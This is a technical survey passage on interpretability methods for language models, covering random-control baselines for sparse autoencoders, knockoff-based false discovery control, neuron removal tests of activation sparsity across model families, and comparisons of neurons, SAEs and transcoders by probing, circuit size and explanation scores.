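The summary of the paper reports that these controls match trained SAEs, with explanation scores of 0.87 against 0.90, probing accuracy of 0.69 against 0.72, and editing scores of 0.73 against 0.72. However, no single control achieved all three. The probing result comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing result from the decoder kept near its start. This table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active units per token:

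| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder does well on probing, but on editing it scores barely better than making no edit. The decoder kept near its starting values matches the trained SAE on editing but falls well behind on five-unit probing. Across all models, layers and controls, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each score, with three training runs per SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-unit probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The controls came surprisingly close to the trained SAEs but did not match them on every score.

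The other layers add little evidence on editing. Trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, so they showed almost no benefit that a control could fail to match.

The explanation scores are less certain because they come from a single run with 200 units per SAE. In a similar test with 200 units, Chanin found that scores from repeated runs on the same SAE had a standard deviation of 0.010. At that noise level, a difference of 0.03 between two single runs is only about twice the standard deviation of such differences. The frozen encoder's result is clearer, since only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Explanation scores can therefore distinguish units that respond to random directions from units that respond to learned ones.

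### How random a partly trained SAE is

Explanation scores and sparse probing use only the encoder, because they depend on when a unit is active and ignore what its direction adds to the reconstruction. Chanin demonstrated this on an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 units. He shuffled the decoder so that each unit had another unit's direction. He also built a completely random SAE with the same number of active units:

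| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Completely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Probing, five units | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Shuffling did not change the first two scores, even though the SAE could no longer reconstruct anything. This makes a high explanation score for an SAE with a frozen decoder less surprising, since its encoder has learned from 500 million tokens. That score still shows that explanation scores are not evidence that the decoder directions are right.

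Keeping the decoder near its start also leaves room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × new direction

where the new direction is perpendicular to the first and training can choose it freely. A unit that begins at right angles to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 starting directions lying within 0.8 of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a lucky start, but not partial learning.

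They chose this control because ordinary SAEs also seemed to stay close to their starting directions early in training. After 5% of training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved. They suggest that an SAE can reduce its error mainly by slightly adjusting a large random dictionary. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the single-unit probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Editing in particular seems to need very little change in the directions, provided the encoder can adapt.

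Having many units also raises a random control's score. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will happen to separate French from English or sports from business. Testing on new texts removes only the units that looked good by luck on the first set, and a direction that really does separate two languages will keep doing so. This is why even the completely random SAE reached 0.74 on five-unit probing, where guessing gives 0.5.

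### Scores that miss real differences

Some scores also fail to detect real differences between SAEs. On *SynthSAEBench*'s synthetic data, Chanin found that probing with 16 units was over 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE when the target was a single feature that the dictionary was large enough to include. Yet the average similarity between the learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Explanation scores can have the same problem. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only two units per dimension and four active units per token. Reconstruction was clearly worse than with the usual settings, but the explanation scores were similar.

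Similar SAEs are especially hard to rank. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. A different variant scored highest for each seed on single-unit probing with the original five datasets. Two other scores, both based on deleting units, fell during training when the test removed 500 units, which would suggest that training made the SAE worse.

Some scores distinguish trained SAEs from random controls better than others. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations on labelled photographs. Scores that matched units to the labelled concepts were much lower for both random controls than for the trained SAEs, while another score, called MS, hardly changed. The scores differed because they used the same data in different ways, so a random control can test the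 score as well as the SAE.

### Replies from defenders of SAEs

Some researchers saw the results from random networks as a problem with evaluation rather than with SAEs. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter predicted that good SAEs would find much worse features in random networks than in trained ones. Another argued that the scores were similar because units for single tokens are the easiest to describe. This commenter would not expect a random network to contain, for example, a unit that tracks a token's position in the text.

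The entropy results support this reply, but they also show its limits, because SAEs on trained models have many single-token units too. If these units raise the average explanation score, the average is weak evidence about the more abstract units that interest researchers most. Reporting explanation scores separately for low-entropy and high-entropy units would address the objection.

Another commenter conceded more, and was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model. This may not matter to someone who wants to organise a collection of texts, but it matters to someone who wants to know how a model works. A feature's effects on the model's output are better evidence of how the model works. Besides deleting features, Bricken and colleagues held them at high values and found that the text the model then wrote matched their interpretations of those features.

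Korznikov and colleagues consider a different defence, that an SAE might represent a concept with a group of units even if no single unit matches it. They reply that this would undermine the main uses of SAEs, because researchers label and edit units one at a time. They add that in five-unit probing the best control was only 3% to 8% behind the trained SAE. Those percentages understate the gap, since a fall in accuracy from 0.85 to 0.80, as in the table above, means a third more errors.

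Neither group concludes that SAEs learn nothing. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods. They recommend training all three controls with the same data and settings as any new SAE, repeating the runs with several seeds, and reporting the gap on each score separately. Adding a completely random SAE would also be useful, because it shows what score an SAE can get without learning anything.

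### False discoveries among thousands of units

The "dead salmon" in the title of the forum discussion refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs. A scanner measures thousands of locations, and without a correction for the number of tests, some will pass by luck. Likewise, if none of an SAE's 32,000 units were related to sentiment, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still give about 1,600 false positives.

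*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, a statistical method that Barber and Candès introduced in 2015, to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected units. The method generates an artificial partner, or knockoff, for each unit without using the labels. Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other units as its original does. Swapping any unit with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the strengths unchanged.

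A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then predicts the label from the units and their knockoffs together. Let β_j be the weight it gives to unit j and β̃_j the weight it gives to that unit's knockoff. The test statistic is

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

If a unit tells us nothing about the label that the other units don't, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of units with W_j ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many false discoveries have W_j ≥ t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

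(1 + number of units with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of units with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 units on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. Estimating the correlations between all the units would have needed far more data, so he kept only the 512 with the highest average strength. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 units. The formula implies that at most 11 units had a value of −0.158 or lower.

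He concludes that about 25% of the units he examined carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The second claim doesn't follow, because a unit that carries such information may still not be selected. There may be too little data to detect a weak relation, or the unit may duplicate others. The method measures what each unit adds to the rest, so two identical sentiment units could both be left out.

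The 10% limit applies to the average over many uses of the method, so it does not guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 units are false discoveries. More seriously, the limit requires knockoffs that follow the true distribution of the units, and Enkhbayar generated them as if the strengths were Gaussian. One of the selected units is active on only 5% of inputs, so its strength is exactly zero on the other 95%. A Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to distinguish from the original, which breaks the condition that the two can be exchanged. This experiment does not show how far the real false discovery rate is from 10%. Knockoffs that reproduce the zeros would support the guarantee better.

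Even valid knockoffs would only protect against chance associations with the label, and would not show that the model had learned the feature. In a network with random weights, a unit that responds to the word "terrible" still predicts negative reviews, so selecting it would be correct. Repeating the analysis on a randomised copy of Pythia-70M would show how many such discoveries require a trained model.

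## Removing neurons to test whether a model's own units are sparse

Researchers fit SAEs and transcoders to a model, so the sparsity of the result may come from the fitting. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model itself, but L0 is of little use for them because they are seldom exactly zero. Researchers instead keep only the strongest neurons on each token, set the rest to zero, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. A model is functionally sparse if it predicts nearly as well with only a few neurons per token.

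### How the removal test works

Most current language models have gated MLPs, in which neuron j computes two weighted sums of its input, g_j and u_j, and multiplies them after passing one through a function called SiLU:

h_j = SiLU(g_j) × u_j

MLP output = Σ h_j w_j

SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative values and leaves large positive values almost unchanged, so g_j acts as a gate. The neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector, w_j, to the model's activity. Because the activation h_j can be positive or negative, this contribution can point in either of two opposite directions. Some researchers call these the neuron's two poles and study them separately.

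Removing a neuron deletes its term from the sum. A top-k rule keeps the k neurons with the largest |h_j|. A top-p rule keeps the smallest group whose strengths add up to at least a share p of the total. For the lists in the discussion of sparsity measures, a top-p rule with p = 0.9 would keep one strength from list A and three from list B. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found that the two rules gave very similar results. They define critical sparsity as the largest share of activations one can set to zero while the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, larger models generally had higher critical sparsity.

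With a top-k rule, the experimenter chooses how many neurons to keep, just as they choose L0 for a TopK SAE. The finding is how little damage removing the other neurons does.

The test tends to overstate how many neurons a model needs. Ranking neurons by |h_j| leaves out the length of w_j and how later layers use the neuron's output, so a better ranking might keep fewer. Setting the weak neurons to zero can also shift every output, because thousands of weak activations may add up to a nearly constant vector. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the predictions changed a great deal and the reconstruction was worse than guessing the average. Training one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output reversed most of the change in the predictions.

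Gating also concentrates activity without any learning. If g_j and u_j were independent Gaussian noise and the gate set every negative value to zero, the strongest 7.8% of neurons would still account for about 79% of the sum of squared activations. Strong concentration in a gated MLP is therefore weak evidence that training made its neurons sparse.

### The claim that neurons are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also have minor related uses. About 7% do two related things, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

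In a companion paper published in November, Tigges and colleagues tested removing neurons from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each large MLP with many small ones called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts to run. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. Removing the other 92.2% raised the loss by 2.9%.

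This result supports only part of Cammarata's claim. A model could depend on a few strong neurons per token even if each neuron had ten unrelated functions, and neurons with one function each could all be active at once.

### What a 2.9% rise in loss allows

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the loss is 2, a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. That is a small change if it is spread evenly, but the same average rise could come from just 1% of tokens, if the correct token became 330 times less likely in those cases and the rest were unaffected. If those tokens were the answers to arithmetic problems, the model would have lost its ability to do arithmetic while its average loss barely changed.

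Szatkowski and colleagues found that tolerance for removal varies between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in a whole text over several steps, critical sparsity ranged from 51% on a test of pronoun puzzles to 83% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason step by step, removing more activations also tended to lengthen the answers, and on one test of general knowledge more of them ran past the length limit. A single loss figure on ordinary text can't show these effects.

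### Which neurons the percentage includes

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert, which runs on every token whatever the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched and did not include its neurons in the 92.2%. The forum post by inneratom-ai, published later in November, recalculated the share with the shared expert included:

| Neurons included | Kept per layer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
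| Chosen experts only | 320 of 4,096 | 7.8% |
| Shared expert added and kept whole | about 830 of 4,600 | 18% |
| All ranked together, same rise in loss | about 550 of 4,600 | 12% |

The numbers in the lower rows are calculated from the percentages, which imply a shared expert of about 512 neurons. The 12% figure is the fairest summary because it covers every neuron that ran on the token and applies the same rule to all of them when choosing which to keep. It is about 1.5 times the original 7.8%, but the model can still do without 88% of its active neurons at this level of degradation.

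Counting the experts that the router did not choose would also make the share much smaller, without changing the predictions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the router picks 8 of 128 experts, so counting all 128 would divide the share by 16.

### A falling share and a rising number

Because Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures came from one model, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed, rather than fixing how many neurons to keep.

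In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which agrees with the trend Szatkowski and colleagues found. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold. The number would have stayed constant only if the share had fallen to about 1%.

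| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that the families differ even after allowing for their different ranges of size.

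Larger models are sparser when measured by the share of neurons that can be removed, which determines how much computation an engineer can skip. They are less sparse when measured by the number of neurons that contribute to a prediction, all of which an explanation has to account for. The 286,000 neurons needed in the largest Gemma 3 model average about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. Its activation vectors hold 5,376 numbers, so 5,376 linearly independent neurons with freely chosen strengths could produce any MLP output. A description that needs 4,600 neurons per layer is therefore not sparse in the sense of needing far fewer units than dimensions.

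The test may account for part of the rise in the number of neurons needed. It allows the loss to rise by 2.9%, which is a smaller amount for larger models because they usually have a lower loss. A model with a loss of 3 is allowed a rise of 0.087, while one with a loss of 2 is allowed only 0.058. The correction trained by Shabalin and Piotrowski also suggests that many of the neurons kept in a plain removal test could be easily replaced. The figures in the table should therefore be read as upper limits on the number of neurons needed.

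On present evidence, Tigges and colleagues were right that the experts in their model are functionally sparse. Their result does not extend to dense models. In the Gemma 3 family, staying within the same limit on loss requires at least a fifth of the neurons.

### Small groups that carry one behaviour

A model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons for a whole prediction and still use only a few for one part of it. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran ten million prompts and estimated each neuron's influence on the prediction by multiplying its activation by the slope of the log probability of the model's top choice. They then grouped neurons that were often influential on the same prompts.

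They tested each group on new prompts by comparing the model's predictions before and after removal. The measure was the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical. A group explained some of a model's layers on a prompt only if it met all three conditions:

- Removing the group changed the predictions substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- Keeping the group and removing the other neurons in those layers changed them little (at most 0.2).
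- Removing the neurons in those layers, group included, changed them substantially (at least 0.7).

In the last two tests, a few neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts stayed in place. The last condition is necessary because almost any group would look sufficient in a layer that doesn't matter.

One group consists of six neurons in six layers that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing them gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the neurons that are nearly always influential gave 0.053, although those layers contain 86,016 neurons.

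The number of neurons this behaviour needs depends on the test. On prompts that the group explained, removing any one of the six neurons from the group barely changed the predictions, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered. Two of the six preserved the predictions almost as well as all six did. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. This redundancy may also inflate the counts in the 23-model study, since a rule that keeps the strongest neurons will keep all the redundant ones. But not every group is redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

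Groups of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. A random baseline reached 3%, because some groups pass by luck when there are thousands of them and many combinations of layers to try. Requiring a single group to explain at least twelve layers reduced coverage to 3.3%. These results show that some behaviours depend on very few neurons. There may be more such behaviours, because the search covered only the last token of each prompt and may have missed groups that work across several tokens.

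### What counts as one job

The other half of the dispute is about what individual neurons mean. Cammarata's 90% contrasts sharply with a 2023 result, in which the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. The criterion has also changed, because a pole with several related uses now counts as having one main job.

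Whether a neuron seems to mix unrelated uses depends largely on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might list two unrelated uses, but Cammarata sees one use that grew in small steps. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and argues that it explains most of the remaining cases where neurons appear to mix unrelated things.

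The training history supports this account, but a resourceful observer can find a link between almost any two topics. A useful control would be to pair uses from different neurons at random, mix these with the real pairs, and ask judges which pairs seem connected without telling them which are real. If the judges linked the random pairs nearly as often, the 90% would mostly reflect their skill at finding links.

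The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before an auditor ignores it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with the threshold, the layer and the definition of "one thing", and advises against treating it as a precise score. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly found that in Gemma 3 4B, the strongest activations of neurons were about as coherent as those of transcoder features, but neurons did worse when the examples came from the whole range of activation strengths.

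Judging a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes the standard easier to meet. If a neuron is positive on legal text and negative on recipes, each pole meets the standard, even though the neuron responds to two unrelated topics. Judging the poles separately is reasonable when comparing neurons with SAE units, which have no negative activations, but then each neuron should count as two units.

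### Modes and random directions

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's functions by its place in the model's computation. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the output, then cluster these small circuits into groups called modes. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

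This definition depends less on an observer's sense of what belongs together, but the number of modes still depends on the clustering, because a coarser setting would merge modes and a finer one would split them. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in this analysis. These are essential because a random direction mixes many neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to have a single function. If the procedure also sorted a random direction's activity into one or two modes, a low count for neurons would be a product of the procedure. The number of modes per neuron is therefore informative only when compared with the number per random direction.

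### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add rather than by what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

To identify the concepts, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each later number changes when each earlier number changes slightly. Averaging the Jacobians from a large number of token positions gives one matrix J for each layer, which translates a vector in that layer into a list of tokens. For a neuron's contribution,

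J(h_j w_j) = h_j × J w_j

The list of tokens therefore depends only on the neuron's output vector and the sign of its activation. A stronger activation increases the scores without changing their order. A neuron could add two unrelated concepts at once only if its list mixed two unrelated groups of tokens.

A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how this differs from Cammarata's criterion. It is active in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output, which is to promote the token "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. Describing the neuron by its output is more useful for understanding how it affects the next word, but doesn't help much in predicting when it will be active.

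The 1% figure could therefore hold even if the neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, and it can't confirm the 90%. It also depends on the lens, which could miss a contribution that affects later computation without promoting any recognisable token. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy slopes to the average, and that filtering spurious tokens out of the results helps. Noise could hide a second concept or make one appear where there is none.

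Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. The neurons involved in a fact can thus be individually interpretable but numerous, which fits the large numbers in the 23-model study.

### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

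Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts, but even a description that is far too broad can score highly in this easier version of the test.

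The simulation test is harder. A model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token, and these predictions replace the real activations in the network. If L is the loss, the score is in effect

(L with the neuron removed − L with simulated activations) / (largest reduction a simulation could achieve)

For strong activations, the simulations reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. This is better evidence than the detection score, because an overly broad description would activate the neuron in the wrong places and might increase the loss.

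Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, even in new text, but it doesn't rule out other causes of strong activity.

All these results are best for extreme activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is 6% of the total. This is close to the share kept in the removal test on their model, where keeping 7.8% of the neurons on each token means that the average neuron is kept on 7.8% of the tokens its expert receives. The match would be poor in a dense model like the largest Gemma 3, which needs 21.5% of its activations. Descriptions that held only for the most extreme 6% would cover less than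 a third of those. Testing descriptions on the activations that the removal test keeps would show whether the sparse neurons and the interpretable ones are the same.

### Selectivity that comes from the router

Neurons in experts often look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. The 23-model study found that this was true only on the tokens the router sent to the expert. A neuron may respond to both country names and chemical formulas, but if its expert receives only text about geography, nobody will see its response to the formulas.

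To test the router's contribution, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with k-means clustering instead. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective with this sorting as with the router's. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping similar tokens, which would make many kinds of unit look more selective.

The selectivity is still real, because the router is part of the model and a response that never occurs in use can't affect a prediction. Someone explaining how the whole model works can reasonably describe the neuron as a unit for countries. But the result counts against the broader claim that training gives each neuron one job, because part of the selectivity comes from the router. The study did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed, so the router may matter less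 there.

The choice of texts can likewise make a neuron's role look narrower than it is, even in a dense model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised this objection to Goodfire's work and proposed testing neurons on nonsense, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A neuron may have a different role in these texts than in ordinary web text. The removal test has the same limitation, because neurons whose removal barely changes the loss on ordinary text may matter on unusual inputs.

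## Comparing neurons, learned dictionaries and classical decompositions

Researchers have often compared neurons with SAE features, and the results disagree. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) found that 100 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet were significantly easier to explain than 100 random neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found only small differences on a standard benchmark. Both results can be right because the two studies controlled for different things.

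### What has to be equal

| Condition | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | Units that depend on a long context are harder to describe, and some layers have more of them |
| L0 | A method that may use more units reconstructs better, and its units give a probe more to work with |
| Number of units | More candidates give a probe more chances to find a good one |
| Reconstruction, or effect on predictions | A method can score well by leaving out the activity that is hardest to describe |
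| Units sampled and examples shown | The strongest examples make most units look cleaner |
| Judge and instructions | Scores can change although the units are the same |

Two descriptions with the same L0 can differ in length, because naming an active unit takes more bits when there are more units to choose from. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. Naming one of those 20,480 units takes about 14.3 bits, while naming one unit of a transcoder with 262,144 units takes 18 bits. Fifty active transcoder units therefore take about as many bits to name as 63 active neurons.

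A random sample of units from a large dictionary consists mostly of rare features, which may account for little of the activity on a typical token. The average score over such a sample can therefore differ greatly from an average that weights each unit by how often it is active.

### Trade-off curves

Two methods usually differ in both L0 and error, so measuring each one at a single setting seldom shows which is better. If one dictionary uses 30 active units and explains 70% of the variance, and another uses 60 and explains 80%, either could be more efficient. Researchers therefore train or prune each method to several values of L0 and plot error against L0. A method whose curve is lower everywhere is better by that measure of error. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how many active units are acceptable.

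The same applies to probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. Comparing probes on an SAE with an L0 of 20 and one with an L0 of 200 would therefore partly measure the difference in L0.

A trade-off curve also depends on which error it plots. Reconstruction error counts errors in every part of the activation vector, while the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions counts only errors that affect the next-token prediction. A better curve doesn't guarantee better features, as the synthetic tests with too low an L0 showed.

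### Neurons and SAEs on one benchmark

Ye and colleagues ran the tests in *SAEBench* on neurons, SAEs and transcoders. These are some of the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Units | Explained variance | Absorption (lower is better) | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.087 | 0.846 |
| Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.025 | 0.854 |
| All neurons | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.827 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.16 | 0.000 | 0.768 |
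| Model with random weights | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.798 |

No row for neurons matches the SAE on both L0 and reconstruction. Using all the neurons gives a perfect reconstruction but no sparsity, and keeping only ten loses most of the output. The SAE and the full set of neurons have similar probing scores, but that comparison is between a sparse description and a dense one.

The last row also weakens the result. If guessing gives 0.5, the model with random weights achieves about nine tenths of the trained neurons' improvement over guessing. The neurons' near-zero absorption (few general units with hidden exceptions) may not be an advantage, because the random model also has almost none and a set of units with no clean general unit could score close to zero too.

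Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, reported a much larger gap. They studied how Gemma 2 models recall facts and scored units by how well a language model could predict their activations. SAE features from the activity after the MLP scored about 0.6, roughly four times as high as neurons. Features from an SAE trained on the MLP's own neurons also scored about 0.6, so the difference in location does not explain the gap. However, they did not match L0, and neurons are active far more often than SAE features, so a description has to cover many weak activations to predict a neuron well.

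### Transcoders and SAEs

Transcoders have scored higher than SAEs on explanation tests when both were trained on the same model and data. A skip transcoder adds a direct affine connection from the layer's input to its output, so its sparse units only have to account for the rest of the output. This lowers reconstruction error without affecting explanation scores.

This comparison uses the same model and data but different tasks, because a transcoder isn't given the vector it has to reproduce. The two reconstruction errors therefore measure different things. The skip connection also makes L0 harder to interpret, because it can produce part of the output when no unit is active.

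*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders and SAEs on a transformer whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few neurons' vectors, so the correct vectors are known. The transcoder's directions were 52.6% closer to the true vectors than the SAE's, measured by average cosine similarity, and its final error was 3.8 times lower. This is good evidence that transcoders are better at recovering the units of a sparse MLP. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the transcoder had the same form as the layer it was copying and received the layer's input, which the SAE did not.

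### How small a circuit can be

Some researchers compare units by the size of the circuits they give. A circuit is a set of units that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and calculated

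faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb, and m(nothing) is the value of m when every unit is set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit gives the same m as the full model. Completeness is the same formula applied to everything outside the circuit, and it should be 0.

Earlier studies compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which they called neurons. The output is Σ h_j w_j, where h_j is the activation of neuron j and w_j is its output weight vector, so a single active neuron changes nearly all 4,096 coordinates. Nothing in the architecture encourages one coordinate to have one function. The activations are different because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately. Building circuits from activations instead of output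 coordinates made the circuits about 100 times smaller and removed most of the SAEs' advantage.

The method of choosing the units removed the rest. Testing every possible circuit would take too long, so researchers estimate each unit's influence and keep the highest-ranked ones. If v is the unit's activation on the original sentence and v′ its activation on a version with the other verb form, a simple estimate is

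influence = (v − v′) × slope of m with respect to v

The slope changes as v moves from v′ to v. Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points in between, ten in this study. RelP, a newer method, instead treats parts of the network as constants, including the attention weights and the factor by which SiLU scales its input. This makes the network much closer to linear, and one calculation gives all the slopes. The final test still uses the original network.

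When units were ranked by integrated gradients, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. When they were ranked by RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, making the neuron circuits as sparse as the SAE circuits. RelP improved the results only slightly for SAEs on MLP outputs. Circuit size therefore depends on the ranking method as well as the units, because a noisy ranking places useless units above important ones.

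This comparison is better matched than most because it used the same model, sentences and test, and measured faithfulness across a range of circuit sizes. The remaining differences favoured the SAEs, which had more than twice as many units per layer. An SAE circuit could also include the reconstruction error as a single unit, however much information that error carried.

The result covers only one grammatical behaviour, tested on 40 pairs for each of four sentence types. A small circuit is also not necessarily readable. In a second experiment, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Scaling the activity of one of them changed the model's answer from the capital to the state on most questions. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete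 circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons and transcoders give similar circuits, they may share some units. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing each transcoder feature with individual neurons.

A transcoder unit reads one direction, but a gated neuron, with activation SiLU(g) × u, reads two: W_gate for g and W_up for u. When g is large and positive, the activation is close to g × u, and its slope with respect to the input is approximately

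u W_gate + g W_up

If g and u are of similar size, the slope points along W_up + W_gate when u is positive and along W_up − W_gate when u is negative, so each neuron behaves like two units, one for each sign of u. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have cosine similarities above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

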